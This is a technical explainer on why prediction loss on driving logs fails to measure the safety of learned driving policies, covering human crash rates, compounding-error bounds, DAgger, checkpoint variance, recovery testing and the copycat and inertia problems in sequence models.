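# Evaluating the Safety of Learned Driving Policies Beyond Prediction Loss

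## What prediction loss measures and what reliability driving requires

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path for a separate controller to follow. Engineers commonly train such a policy on recordings of human driving and track its progress by prediction loss, the average mismatch between the policy's output and what the recorded driver did. Prediction loss is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to safety because a policy can predict human drivers very closely and still drive badly. Developers, regulators and researchers therefore look for other evidence, and they disagree about whether to rely most on better scores on recorded data, driving in simulation, estimates of rare failures, crash records from public roads, or a structured safety argument.

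Much of the difficulty is scale. A prediction loss might average over a million recorded moments of driving, but on US roads someone dies only about once in a hundred billion such moments.

### Driving logs and the policies trained on them

A driving log records what a vehicle sensed and what its driver did. According to *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018), the vehicle usually has one or more cameras and sensors for position and speed, and the log sometimes includes a direct record of the control signals. Each frame of the log pairs an observation oᵢ with the action aᵢ that the driver took at that moment. Codevilla and colleagues added a navigation command to each pair, such as "turn left at the next intersection", because an image of an intersection does not show where the driver meant to go.

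Behaviour cloning treats this list as an ordinary supervised learning problem. A neural network F with adjustable parameters θ receives the observation and outputs a predicted action âᵢ. A loss function ℓ scores the mismatch between âᵢ and aᵢ, and an optimiser changes θ in small steps to make the total as low as it can:

θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces behaviour cloning back to ALVINN, a small network by Dean Pomerleau that learned to predict the steering-wheel angle from camera and radar images and kept a test vehicle in its lane on public roads. NVIDIA later trained a much larger network to steer a commercial car on highways and residential streets. By 2020, behaviour cloning was the dominant way to train "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. Tampuu and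 colleagues judged that it worked quite well for simple tasks such as lane following but still had difficulty with complicated or rare traffic situations.

The formula above has no terms for lanes, collisions or traffic law. Anything a policy learns about them comes from how the recorded drivers' actions depended on them.

A single camera image also leaves out information a driver needs, such as how fast the car ahead is moving or that a pedestrian has just walked behind a parked van. Many policies are therefore sequence models, which take a series of past observations as input. A recurrent network keeps an internal state hₜ, updates it with every frame as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and computes the action from it, so information from earlier frames can persist. In the designs that Tampuu and colleagues surveyed, the most common arrangement was a convolutional network that extracted features from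 each image and passed them to a recurrent network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory, a design with learned gates that control what the state retains). A transformer takes in a whole window of past observations together instead of keeping a running state. For each element, such as an image patch, another vehicle's track or a piece of a map, it computes a weighted combination of the others, with weights that depend on their content. The loss depends only on the predictions, so an LSTM and a transformer that make the same predictions get the same score.

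### The loss formulas

Three formulas cover most of what developers report. Suppose the log holds N moments. For a policy that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, the standard choice is squared error:

squared error = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖²

Doubling a mistake quadruples its cost. Leaving out the square gives the absolute error, which puts relatively less weight on large mistakes.

Some policies output probabilities instead, for instance over steering angles sorted into bins. For these the natural score is log loss, where p(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the driver really took:

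log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | oᵢ)

With natural logarithms, log loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 13.8 for a probability of one in a million. If a policy's output is a normal distribution of fixed width centered on its best guess, log loss is squared error, rescaled and shifted by a constant.

For a policy that plans a path, the usual score is average displacement error. It compares the recorded position xᵢₜ with the predicted position x̂ᵢₜ at each of T future steps:

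average displacement error = (1/(N·T)) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖xᵢₜ − x̂ᵢₜ‖

The result is in metres. A path that drifts steadily from the recorded one and ends 3 m away scores only about 1.5 m, so many benchmarks also report the displacement at the last step.

Computing these scores on a log is called open-loop, or offline, evaluation. The policy's actions don't affect what it observes next, so if it steers toward a ditch, the next frame still shows the road as the human driver saw it from the middle of the lane. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives in a simulator or a real car, and its actions determine what it observes next. Closed-loop scores measure the resulting driving. Codevilla and colleagues, for example, measured the share of trips completed, the share of the distance covered, and the kilometres between infractions such as collisions or driving on the sidewalk.

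When a policy drives, its small mistakes can compound, each one taking the car further from the situations in the log. But even without this compounding, a policy with a low loss can fail often. This follows from arithmetic, given how reliable driving has to be.

### The reliability of human drivers

Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for road safety, tracks deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, based on a projected 36,640 deaths, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a newer estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, but the rate is usually lower in the first half than over the full year, so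 1.10 is still the better annual figure.

Crashes of any kind are far more common than deaths. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles, or 1.9 per million miles (one per 533,000 miles). The rate per vehicle is higher because many crashes involve several vehicles. The US National Safety Council reproduces an official count of 10.945 million vehicles in those crashes, or one involvement per 301,000 miles. The council's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 13.1 million crashes for the year, more than double the police-reported figure.

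Comparing these rates with a prediction loss requires converting miles into decisions. Suppose a car averages 30 mph and its policy outputs a new action ten times a second. It then makes 36,000 decisions an hour, or 1,200 a mile, which comes to about 1.2 × 10¹¹ decisions over 100 million miles. A validation set, the part of a log that developers hold back from training to score the policy, might contain one million frames. At ten frames a second and the same average speed, it covers about 28 hours, or 830 miles.

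| Event (US, 2024) | Miles per event | Decisions per event | Million-frame validation sets per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 533,000 | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 640 |
| Crash with injury but no death | 1.96 million | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 2,400 |
| Fatal crash | 91 million | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 109,000 |

Real datasets can cover less driving than their frame counts suggest. Codevilla and colleagues recorded with three cameras at ten frames a second, which produced 108,000 images an hour, so a million images would cover only about nine hours. The largest public urban driving dataset they knew of in 2018 held 10,000 hours. At 30 mph that is 300,000 miles, roughly the distance an average vehicle covers between one police-reported crash and the next.

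The decision counts are not a strict error budget, because a crash normally takes more than one bad decision, other road users brake and swerve, and some crashes are entirely someone else's fault. The human fatality rate also varies a good deal with the place and the driver. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, and crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 0.36 of the 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles nationally in 2024. A fair target therefore depends on the system's operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive) and on whether the comparison is with all drivers or only sober ones. The number of miles needed to prove that a system has met its target is a separate statistical problem. These adjustments change the target by a small factor at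 most, whereas the amount of driving per fatal crash is about 100,000 times the amount in a validation set.

### How an average hides failure

Two hypothetical policies output a target position for the car and are scored at ten frames a second. Policy A is 0.2 m off on every frame. Policy B is 0.1 m off, except on one frame in 10,000, where it is 10 m off, far enough to aim the car at oncoming traffic or the pavement.

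Suppose policy A is off by 0.2 m on every frame, while policy B is off by 0.1 m on 9,999 of every 10,000 frames and by 10 m on the remaining one. B's mean error is 0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 10, or about 0.101 m, roughly half of A's. Squared error gives large mistakes more weight, but B's mean squared error is still about half of A's, at 0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100, or about 0.02 m², compared with 0.04 m². At 10 frames per second, however, B makes a 10 m error about every 17 minutes, or every eight miles at roughly 30 mph, while A's constant 0.2 m error could pass for an ordinary position in the lane.

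A wrong target that lasts a tenth of a second may not cause a crash, because the car has inertia and the next frame's output may correct the error. But even if only one failure in a hundred caused a crash, B would crash about every 830 miles, roughly 360 times as often as the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash.

B would have the lower squared error until its 10 m failures came more often than once in about 3,300 frames, or every five and a half minutes. It would have the lower mean error until they came every ten seconds.

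As a policy approaches human reliability, its failures have almost no effect on the average error. A 10 m error once in 6.4 × 10⁸ frames, the rate of police-reported crashes, adds 16 billionths of a metre to the mean. A policy that failed a thousand times as often would add about 0.016 mm, which is too little to guide a choice between two policies. Searching the validation set for individual failures does not help either. If a policy failed at a hundred times the human crash rate and its failures were independent, about 85 percent of million-frame validation sets would contain no failures. Log loss is also insensitive to rare failures. Giving the right action a probability of one in a million on one frame in 10,000 raises the average by 0.0014.

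The same averaging happens during training. Logs consist mostly of driving straight at a steady speed, and Tampuu and colleagues warn that a model optimised for average accuracy may trade performance on rare, difficult cases for more precise imitation of common, easy ones. Developers can reweight the data to counter this. Codevilla and colleagues sorted their training frames into eight bins by steering angle and drew equally from each, so that sharp turns counted for more. That helps with turns, but steering angle is only a loose proxy for danger. For example, a frame in which the driver holds the wheel straight while a child waits at the kerb falls into the fullest bin, where each frame is drawn least often.

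Even on a single frame, the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it would do. Driving half a metre too far left gets the same loss on an empty road as beside a cyclist, and stopping a metre before the line gets the same loss as stopping a metre past it. A one-degree heading error held for a second moves a car 9 cm sideways at 5 m/s and 52 cm at 30 m/s, but a loss on the heading angle is the same at both speeds. Errors of the same average size can also have different effects over time. Codevilla and colleagues note that steering errors that vary randomly from frame to frame may only make the car wobble around the right path, whereas a consistent bias to one side inevitably causes a crash if it lasts long enough.

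Loss also penalizes safe driving whenever it differs from the recorded driver's. A policy that brakes earlier for a crossing than the human did incurs loss on every frame until the two speeds match again. If the human was speeding, a policy that keeps to the speed limit is penalized too. Tampuu and colleagues observe that several ways of behaving in a situation may be equally correct, so similarity to one expert's style may be an unfair measure of driving ability.

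A policy that causes a collision can even get a lower prediction loss than one that drives safely. For example, if an obstacle is in the middle of a wide lane, half of the recorded drivers might pass 2 m to the left of its centre and half 2 m to the right. A policy that always passes on the left, as the first half did, matches those drivers but is 4 m away from the others, so its mean squared error is 8 m². A policy that drives straight into the obstacle is always 2 m away and has an error of 4 m², the lowest possible for any single path. Both policies have a mean absolute error of 2 m. Log loss handles this case better, because a policy can assign a probability of one half to each side and get a log loss of only 0.69. But a policy that always passes safely on the left, and assigns zero probability to passing on the right, has infinite log loss if even one recorded driver went right.

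## How small prediction errors grow once the policy drives

At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), a car whose heading is off by half a degree moves sideways at 13 cm a second. If nothing corrects the error, the car is a metre out of place after 7.6 seconds, enough to put its wheels over the line in a typical lane. Now suppose the error is still half a degree, so the squared error on a driving log is the same, but its direction, left or right, is chosen at random ten times a second. Most of the sideways movement cancels, and after 7.6 seconds the car is typically only about 11 cm out of place. It would typically take nearly ten minutes to drift a metre.

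The policy usually corrects the error, because it keeps receiving new images of the road. Suppose it turns the car back toward the centre of the lane by one degree for every metre of offset. A half-degree bias then pushes the car half a metre off centre, where the correction balances the bias and the car stops drifting.

But a policy can learn this correction only if the log contains it, and careful drivers rarely stray far from the centre. A policy that learned the correction backwards would turn the car away from the centre by one degree per metre. If the recorded drivers never strayed more than 10 cm, its heading would differ from the right one by at most 0.2 degrees on any frame. It would therefore get a lower loss than the policy with the half-degree bias, which stays in its lane. When the backwards policy drives, its offset doubles every 2.6 seconds, growing from 1 cm to a metre in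 under 18 seconds.

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training log and those the policy meets when it drives. Compounding error is the growth of mistakes that results from this shift. Developers can't remove the shift by collecting the right situations in advance, because the situations the policy meets change whenever its weights change, and the only way to sample them is to let the policy drive.

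### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Divide a trip into T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and count any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. Let ε be the policy's average mistake rate in the situations the expert visits, and let J be the expected total cost of a trip. Then, for a policy π and an expert π*,

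J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance of a mistake somewhere on the trip is at most Tε. After that mistake, the car may be in a situation the log does not cover, and in the worst case each of the remaining decisions, up to T of them, incurs a penalty of 1. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound, T²ε.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. If it makes a mistake once in 10,000 decisions, the bound on the extra cost is 600² × 0.0001 = 36, equivalent to 3.6 seconds of the worst possible driving. If each mistake affected only one decision, the extra cost would be at most 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06.

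These are worst-case bounds, and a real policy may do far better. The quadratic bound also stops being informative after 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes, because it then exceeds the highest cost possible for a trip.

Still, some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. Its formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a sequence with two possible values, where one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip reverses the effect. With the numbers above, the model makes 0.06 mistakes on average when it receives the correct previous item each time, and about 17 when it has to use its own predictions.

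In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) derived the same quadratic growth with a different argument, for tasks that have no fixed end and in which later outcomes count for less.

### Asking the expert to label the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts by training a policy with ordinary behaviour cloning. That policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. In the early rounds, the expert can also drive part of the time, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

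One test of DAgger used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A simple linear controller set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of how to recover. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled frames per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

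In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the expert had never been. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the policy learned to get out of them.

DAgger's guarantee replaces the quadratic term with one that can be linear:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′ + a constant

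Here ε′ is the mistake rate of the best available policy over all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The figure of 0.06 comes from setting u = 1 and ε′ = ε and leaving out the constant. In practice ε′ may be higher than ε, because some of the new situations are difficult.

How much this helps depends on u. A driver can correct a slight drift within a second or two, so u is small for lane keeping. But if the policy pulls out in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to prevent the crash. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. DAgger also requires a half-trained policy to drive, which is easy in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

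### Why newer theory finds both no growth and exponential growth

The quadratic bound starts from the chance of a mistake at one decision and multiplies by T to get the chance of a mistake on the whole trip. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the chance for the whole trip directly. Their proof uses the fact that the policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is driving. Minimising log loss amounts to fitting the probability of entire recorded trips, and this keeps the chance of any disagreement low however long the trips are. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they showed that with probability 1 − δ,

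extra cost ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the highest total cost of a trip. T does not appear. With a million candidates and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 140R/n, so 14,000 recorded trips would limit the extra cost to 1 percent of R, whether a trip lasts a minute or an hour. (A neural network has vastly more than a million possible settings, so a realistic figure would be larger.) If every decision can cost up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T².

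The proof requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly. If none does, the remaining error can again grow with the length of the trip. The bound also stays independent of T only if the candidates share their parameters across time steps, as most neural networks do. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to imitate. When penalties add up at every decision, the number of trips needed can grow with T², even if the expert is available to answer questions.

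Foster and colleagues trained networks of the same design as the expert to control a simulated walking robot or play an Atari game. They found that longer episodes did not significantly widen the gap between the network and the expert. The gap did widen in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences also required a more complex expert.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reached a much more pessimistic result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A model that picks a word or a chess move can be exactly right, but a predicted steering angle almost never matches the driver's exactly. If any difference counts as a mistake, the mistake rate is close to 1 however well the policy has learned, and bounds based on that rate are useless. They therefore measured the distance between the policy's actions and the expert's. They constructed tasks in which the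 error during execution, over T decisions, is at least on the order of 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. At ten decisions a second, that factor passes 100 in under ten seconds. The 1.05 comes from the constructed tasks and is not an estimate for cars.

The growth occurs even though the systems in these tasks are stable, meaning the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot use the recordings to tell them apart. Each expert's corrections work in its own system but make errors grow in the other, much like the backwards steering policy. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert. In a simulation of one such system, it eventually performed better than every learned policy.

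This lower bound applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on that state. If the system itself can be unstable, exponential error growth is unavoidable for every method that learns only from recordings of the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

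The theorems are consistent because they use different measures of error. Foster and colleagues assume that the policy can learn to match the expert's actions exactly, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is impossible for real-valued actions. Sorting steering angles into bins only partly solves the problem, because the rounding error within a bin can itself grow.

Driving fits the assumptions of Foster and colleagues poorly. Human drivers are inconsistent, and they react to things that the car's sensors may not record, such as a glance from another driver. The exponential result does not fit perfectly either, because it depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know quite well how a car responds to steering, so they can restrict training to policies that bring the car back to its path. They know much less about how other road users will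 respond, so the theory gives more reason for confidence about lane keeping than about merging into traffic.

### Two remedies that need no expert on call

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) studied action chunking, a common practice in robotics in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before using a new observation. They proved that if the system is stable on its own, long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially, because each error has time to die away before the policy reacts to it.

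A car's position in its lane is not stable in this sense, because a heading error persists if the driver holds the wheel straight. The guarantee fits better when the policy outputs a target path and a separate controller keeps the car on it, provided the path is fixed to the road rather than to the car's current position. Chunking also delays reactions. At 15 m/s, a car executing a one-second chunk travels 15 m without responding to anything new, such as a child stepping off the kerb.

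The other practice is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions while recording some of the data. The expert then has to correct the errors these cause, so the log contains examples of recovery. Zhang and colleagues proved that this prevents errors from growing exponentially even when the system is unstable without the expert, as long as the expert can bring it back from small disturbances. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise improved the policy about as much as more complicated methods that repeatedly consult the expert. For driving, this practice seems more promising than the first because it leaves the policy free to react at every step.

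A related technique has existed in driving for years. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, notes that NVIDIA trained its steering network partly on artificially shifted and rotated camera views so that it would learn to steer back on course.

### Neighbouring checkpoints can behave very differently

During training, each update uses a small random batch of data, and developers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that neighbouring checkpoints with almost the same prediction loss can perform very differently once they are in control.

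The experiments used simulated walking and running robots and made the task as easy as possible. The expert was deterministic, the data consisted of 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and the imitating network was large enough to represent the expert. The loss on held-out data fell smoothly throughout training, but the reward when the policy controlled the robot swung sharply, even between consecutive updates. To see how small a change in the weights could cause such swings, the researchers took one good checkpoint and moved its weights slightly in two directions that training might have taken. The loss changed smoothly, while the reward jumped up and down.

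Block and colleagues traced the swings to random variation between batches, which the feedback between action and observation amplified. More data did not stop the swings, and neither did larger networks, standard regularisation or transformers that received the previous 32 steps. Much larger batches and a rapidly shrinking step size helped, but they made training slower or required more computation.

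The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights, updated as

average ← β · average + (1 − β) · current weights

with β slightly below 1. Using the averaged weights greatly reduced the swings at almost no cost.

A two-legged robot falls over more easily than a car leaves its lane, so the effect may well be smaller in driving. Even so, the experiments cast doubt on the practice of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They also suggest that developers should repeat closed-loop tests after every retraining, even if the loss barely changes.

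### Measuring recovery directly

If the danger lies in situations that the log does not cover, a natural test is to start the car in one and see whether the policy recovers. Kieto proposes a protocol for this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each run starts the car 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane centre, with its heading correct or off by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. The policy passes if, within five seconds and without a collision, it brings the car to less than 0.5 m from the lane centre and less than 5 degrees from the lane's direction, and keeps it there for one second. Plotting the success rate and recovery time against the starting error shows where the policy begins to fail.

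The protocol has 30 combinations of offset and heading. Running each from 20 places on the map would take only about an hour of simulated driving.

Kieto has not yet run this test, which is meant for a small transformer policy trained on about 3.3 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot. Kieto reports that the policy drove for hours on empty roads without a collision and sometimes returned to its lane after leaving the road, but these are informal observations. The training runs started at most 0.25 m off sideways and 3 degrees off in heading. The proposed test uses offsets up to twelve and ten times as large, respectively.

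Smaller offsets are also worth testing. A car 1.9 m wide has 0.9 m to spare on each side of a 3.7 m lane, so even the smallest offset in the protocol puts it over the line. An offset of 25 cm would be enough to expose the backwards steering policy, because after five seconds its car would be 93 cm from the centre, while a car that corrected properly would be within 7 cm.

The same design works for speed. A tester can start the car 5 m/s too fast before a bend or behind a slower vehicle, and plot how the speed and the gap change over time.

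Sequence models are more complicated to test because the tester has to supply a recent past as well as a starting position. After a reset, Kieto's software fills the policy's five-frame history with copies of the first frame. If the car starts at 15 m/s, those images would show a stationary scene while the speed reading showed a moving car. A policy that relies heavily on the recent past, for example by copying its previous actions, could then fail or succeed because of the artificial history. The tester can avoid this by having another controller drive the car into the offset and hand over to the policy while the car is moving.

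## Why recurrent and sequence models may copy the past instead of reacting

Past images can greatly improve a sequence model's driving because they reveal speeds and hidden road users. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained policies to drive in the CARLA simulator without giving them the car's speed, so a policy could infer it only from changes between images. In dense traffic, policies that received one image completed about 13 of 100 trips on average, while those that also received the six previous images completed about 34.

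But those earlier images also reveal what the driver was doing a moment ago, and drivers rarely change their actions from one frame to the next. In the simulated driving that Chuang and colleagues used for training, steering and acceleration each ran on a scale from −1 to 1. Their combined change between neighbouring frames was less than about 0.03 in 69 percent of cases and more than about 0.3 in only 9 percent. A policy can therefore get a low prediction loss by working out the previous action and repeating it. Researchers often call this copying shortcut the copycat problem.

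### A policy that never leaves the red light

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the shortcut with a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a 60-second recording, at ten frames a second, shows the driver holding the brake until the light turns green and then pressing the throttle. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong on one step in 600, while a policy that responds to the light half a second later than the driver is wrong on five.

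When the copying policy drives, it copies its own last action. It starts with the brake on, so it keeps braking and never moves off. The slower policy does pull away, but half a second late.

Log loss rewards the same shortcut. A policy that always gives a probability of 599/600 to repeating the last action has an average log loss of about 0.012 on this recording. If it takes the most probable action at each step, it stays at the light forever. If it instead samples actions from these probabilities, it moves off after a minute on average, whether the light is red or green.

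This failure can occur even when the car stays on the recorded route and the junction looks just as it did in the log. The past actions now come from the policy instead of a driver who was watching the light. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because a human produced the past actions there too.

### Measuring how much a policy copies

Wen and colleagues proposed that copying arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. Driving meets both conditions. Their experiments used six simulated robot-control tasks, such as hopping, walking and reaching for a target, but no driving tasks. The policies received joint positions but no velocities, so they needed at least two frames to tell how the robot was moving.

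To detect copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict an action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the runs of a cloned policy that received two frames. The cloned policy's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. The network's squared error was about 3 times lower for the cloned policy than for the expert on a running robot, and 38 times lower on a humanoid. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some cloned policies for the running robot never started to move from rest, much like the car at the light.

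Wen and colleagues also noted that in earlier studies, policies given a longer history assigned higher likelihood to held-out expert actions but earned less reward. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because it would have lowered the held-out likelihood. In their own experiments, however, adding a second frame raised the reward in five of the six tasks, although the policies remained well short of the expert. Recurrent networks did about as well as policies with two stacked frames in two tasks and worse in four.

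The hopping robot is the clearest example of a policy with lower loss performing worse. The ordinary two-frame policy had a held-out squared error of 0.0009 and earned a reward of 293, while another policy with more than ten times the error (0.0095) earned 683.

The policy with the higher reward came from adversarial training. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the observations into features eₜ, and a second network tries to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁ from them. Training pushes the encoder to make that recovery difficult. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because the correct next action is usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the second network the correct current action aₜ as well, so that the encoder had to maximise

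H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features and the current action are known. The encoder then has no reason to discard information that the two actions share. The full method, which also limits how much information the features can carry, beat ordinary cloning from two frames in all six tasks. With camera images as input, though, the improvement was not significant.

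### Causal confusion and the inertia problem in driving

Copying is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can achieve low loss by braking only when that light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy does not brake for a pedestrian. If the developer masks the dashboard, the same network has to use the view through the windscreen.

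De Haan and colleagues also report results that Wang and co-workers obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to an overhead image improved the validation score from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94 and collisions from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts varied widely, so their near doubling is only a rough estimate.

Their remedy trains one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, then determines which inputs to keep by letting the policy act or by asking an expert. Each input must represent a separate fact about the world, such as one number for the brake light, but camera pixels do not. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on their robots, it got lower rewards than their adversarial training, even though it could also interact with the environment.

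In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a failure much like the red-light example in a simulated town and called it the inertia problem. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating and has difficulty starting again once it has stopped. These policies received only one image and the current speed, so even a single number about the car's motion can be enough for a policy to learn this shortcut.

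The researchers measured the problem with NoCrash, a benchmark they built in CARLA. It has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, in several kinds of weather and in two towns, one of which is not in the training data. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal within the time limit without a significant collision. Running a red light does not end the trip unless it leads to a crash, so the success rate alone does not measure lawful driving.

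Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failure to inertia when the car had stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. The extra data mostly repeated the same common behaviour, and most of the best success rates came from policies trained on only 10 hours of driving.

To counter the problem, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In the new town and new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

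### ChauffeurNet and the removal of past motion

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a policy that Waymo researchers trained on 30 million examples, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. The policy takes top-down images of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, with the car's own past positions drawn as a trail of points. A recurrent network predicts the future path one point at a time, using a memory of the points it has already predicted.

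With imitation alone, the car sometimes got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have steered around. Bansal and colleagues also warn that a network trained with the car's past positions may learn to stop at a stop sign only if those positions show that the car is already slowing down. When such a policy drives, nobody else starts braking first, so it never stops.

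They therefore hid the trail in half of the training examples, leaving only the current position. To teach recovery, they also shifted the car in some examples by up to half a metre along each axis and rotated it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, so extra loss terms penalised the network for predicting collisions or driving off the road. The final policy drove a real car through turns and stop signs.

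These two changes address different faults. Waymo (2018) reports that its model with hidden past motion learned to respond properly to stop signs and traffic lights, but that disturbances to its path still caused trouble.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, separated the two faults more cleanly with a transformer. They trained versions of one planner on nuPlan, a dataset of real city driving with a simulator, and varied only the information the planner received about its own car. Every version still received up to two seconds of other road users' past motion. Scores run from 0 to 100. In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the policy does.

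| What the planner knew about its own car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, log replay | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Current position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| The same, plus speed, acceleration and steering | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| The same, with these extra values randomly hidden in training | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

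The planner with past motion had the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Training on artificially displaced cars raised the position-only planner's log-replay score from 71.9 to 86.0, but only when the researchers also recentred the scene on the displaced car. Similar training left the planner with past motion at about 65. Training on examples of recovery evidently does little for a policy that mainly extrapolates its own motion.

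Chuang and colleagues tried to keep the useful part of the history. One stream of their network receives all the images and learns to predict only the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. Repeating the last action means predicting zero change, which is wrong whenever the driver does something new. A second stream receives the current image and features from the first stream, and chooses the action. Training the second stream does not alter the first, so this training cannot turn those features back into a record of the last action.

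In dense NoCrash traffic, this raised the number of completed trips from 34 to 52 out of 100. The number was 43 with DAgger, which used 150,000 expert labels for situations the policy had reached, 42 with more weight on moments when the action changes, and 36 with past images randomly hidden. Adversarial training gave only 31, which fits Wen and colleagues' own finding that it helped little with images.

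### Results from 2025 and 2026

The problem persists in newer architectures. In *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), a car follows another vehicle using top-down feature maps from several frames. Aligning the earlier maps with the car's current position makes the background appear to shift by exactly the distance the car has moved. The network can infer the car's past motion from that shift, and the resulting policy cannot drive effectively in closed loop. The proposed remedy is a mask based on what each part of the scene depicts.

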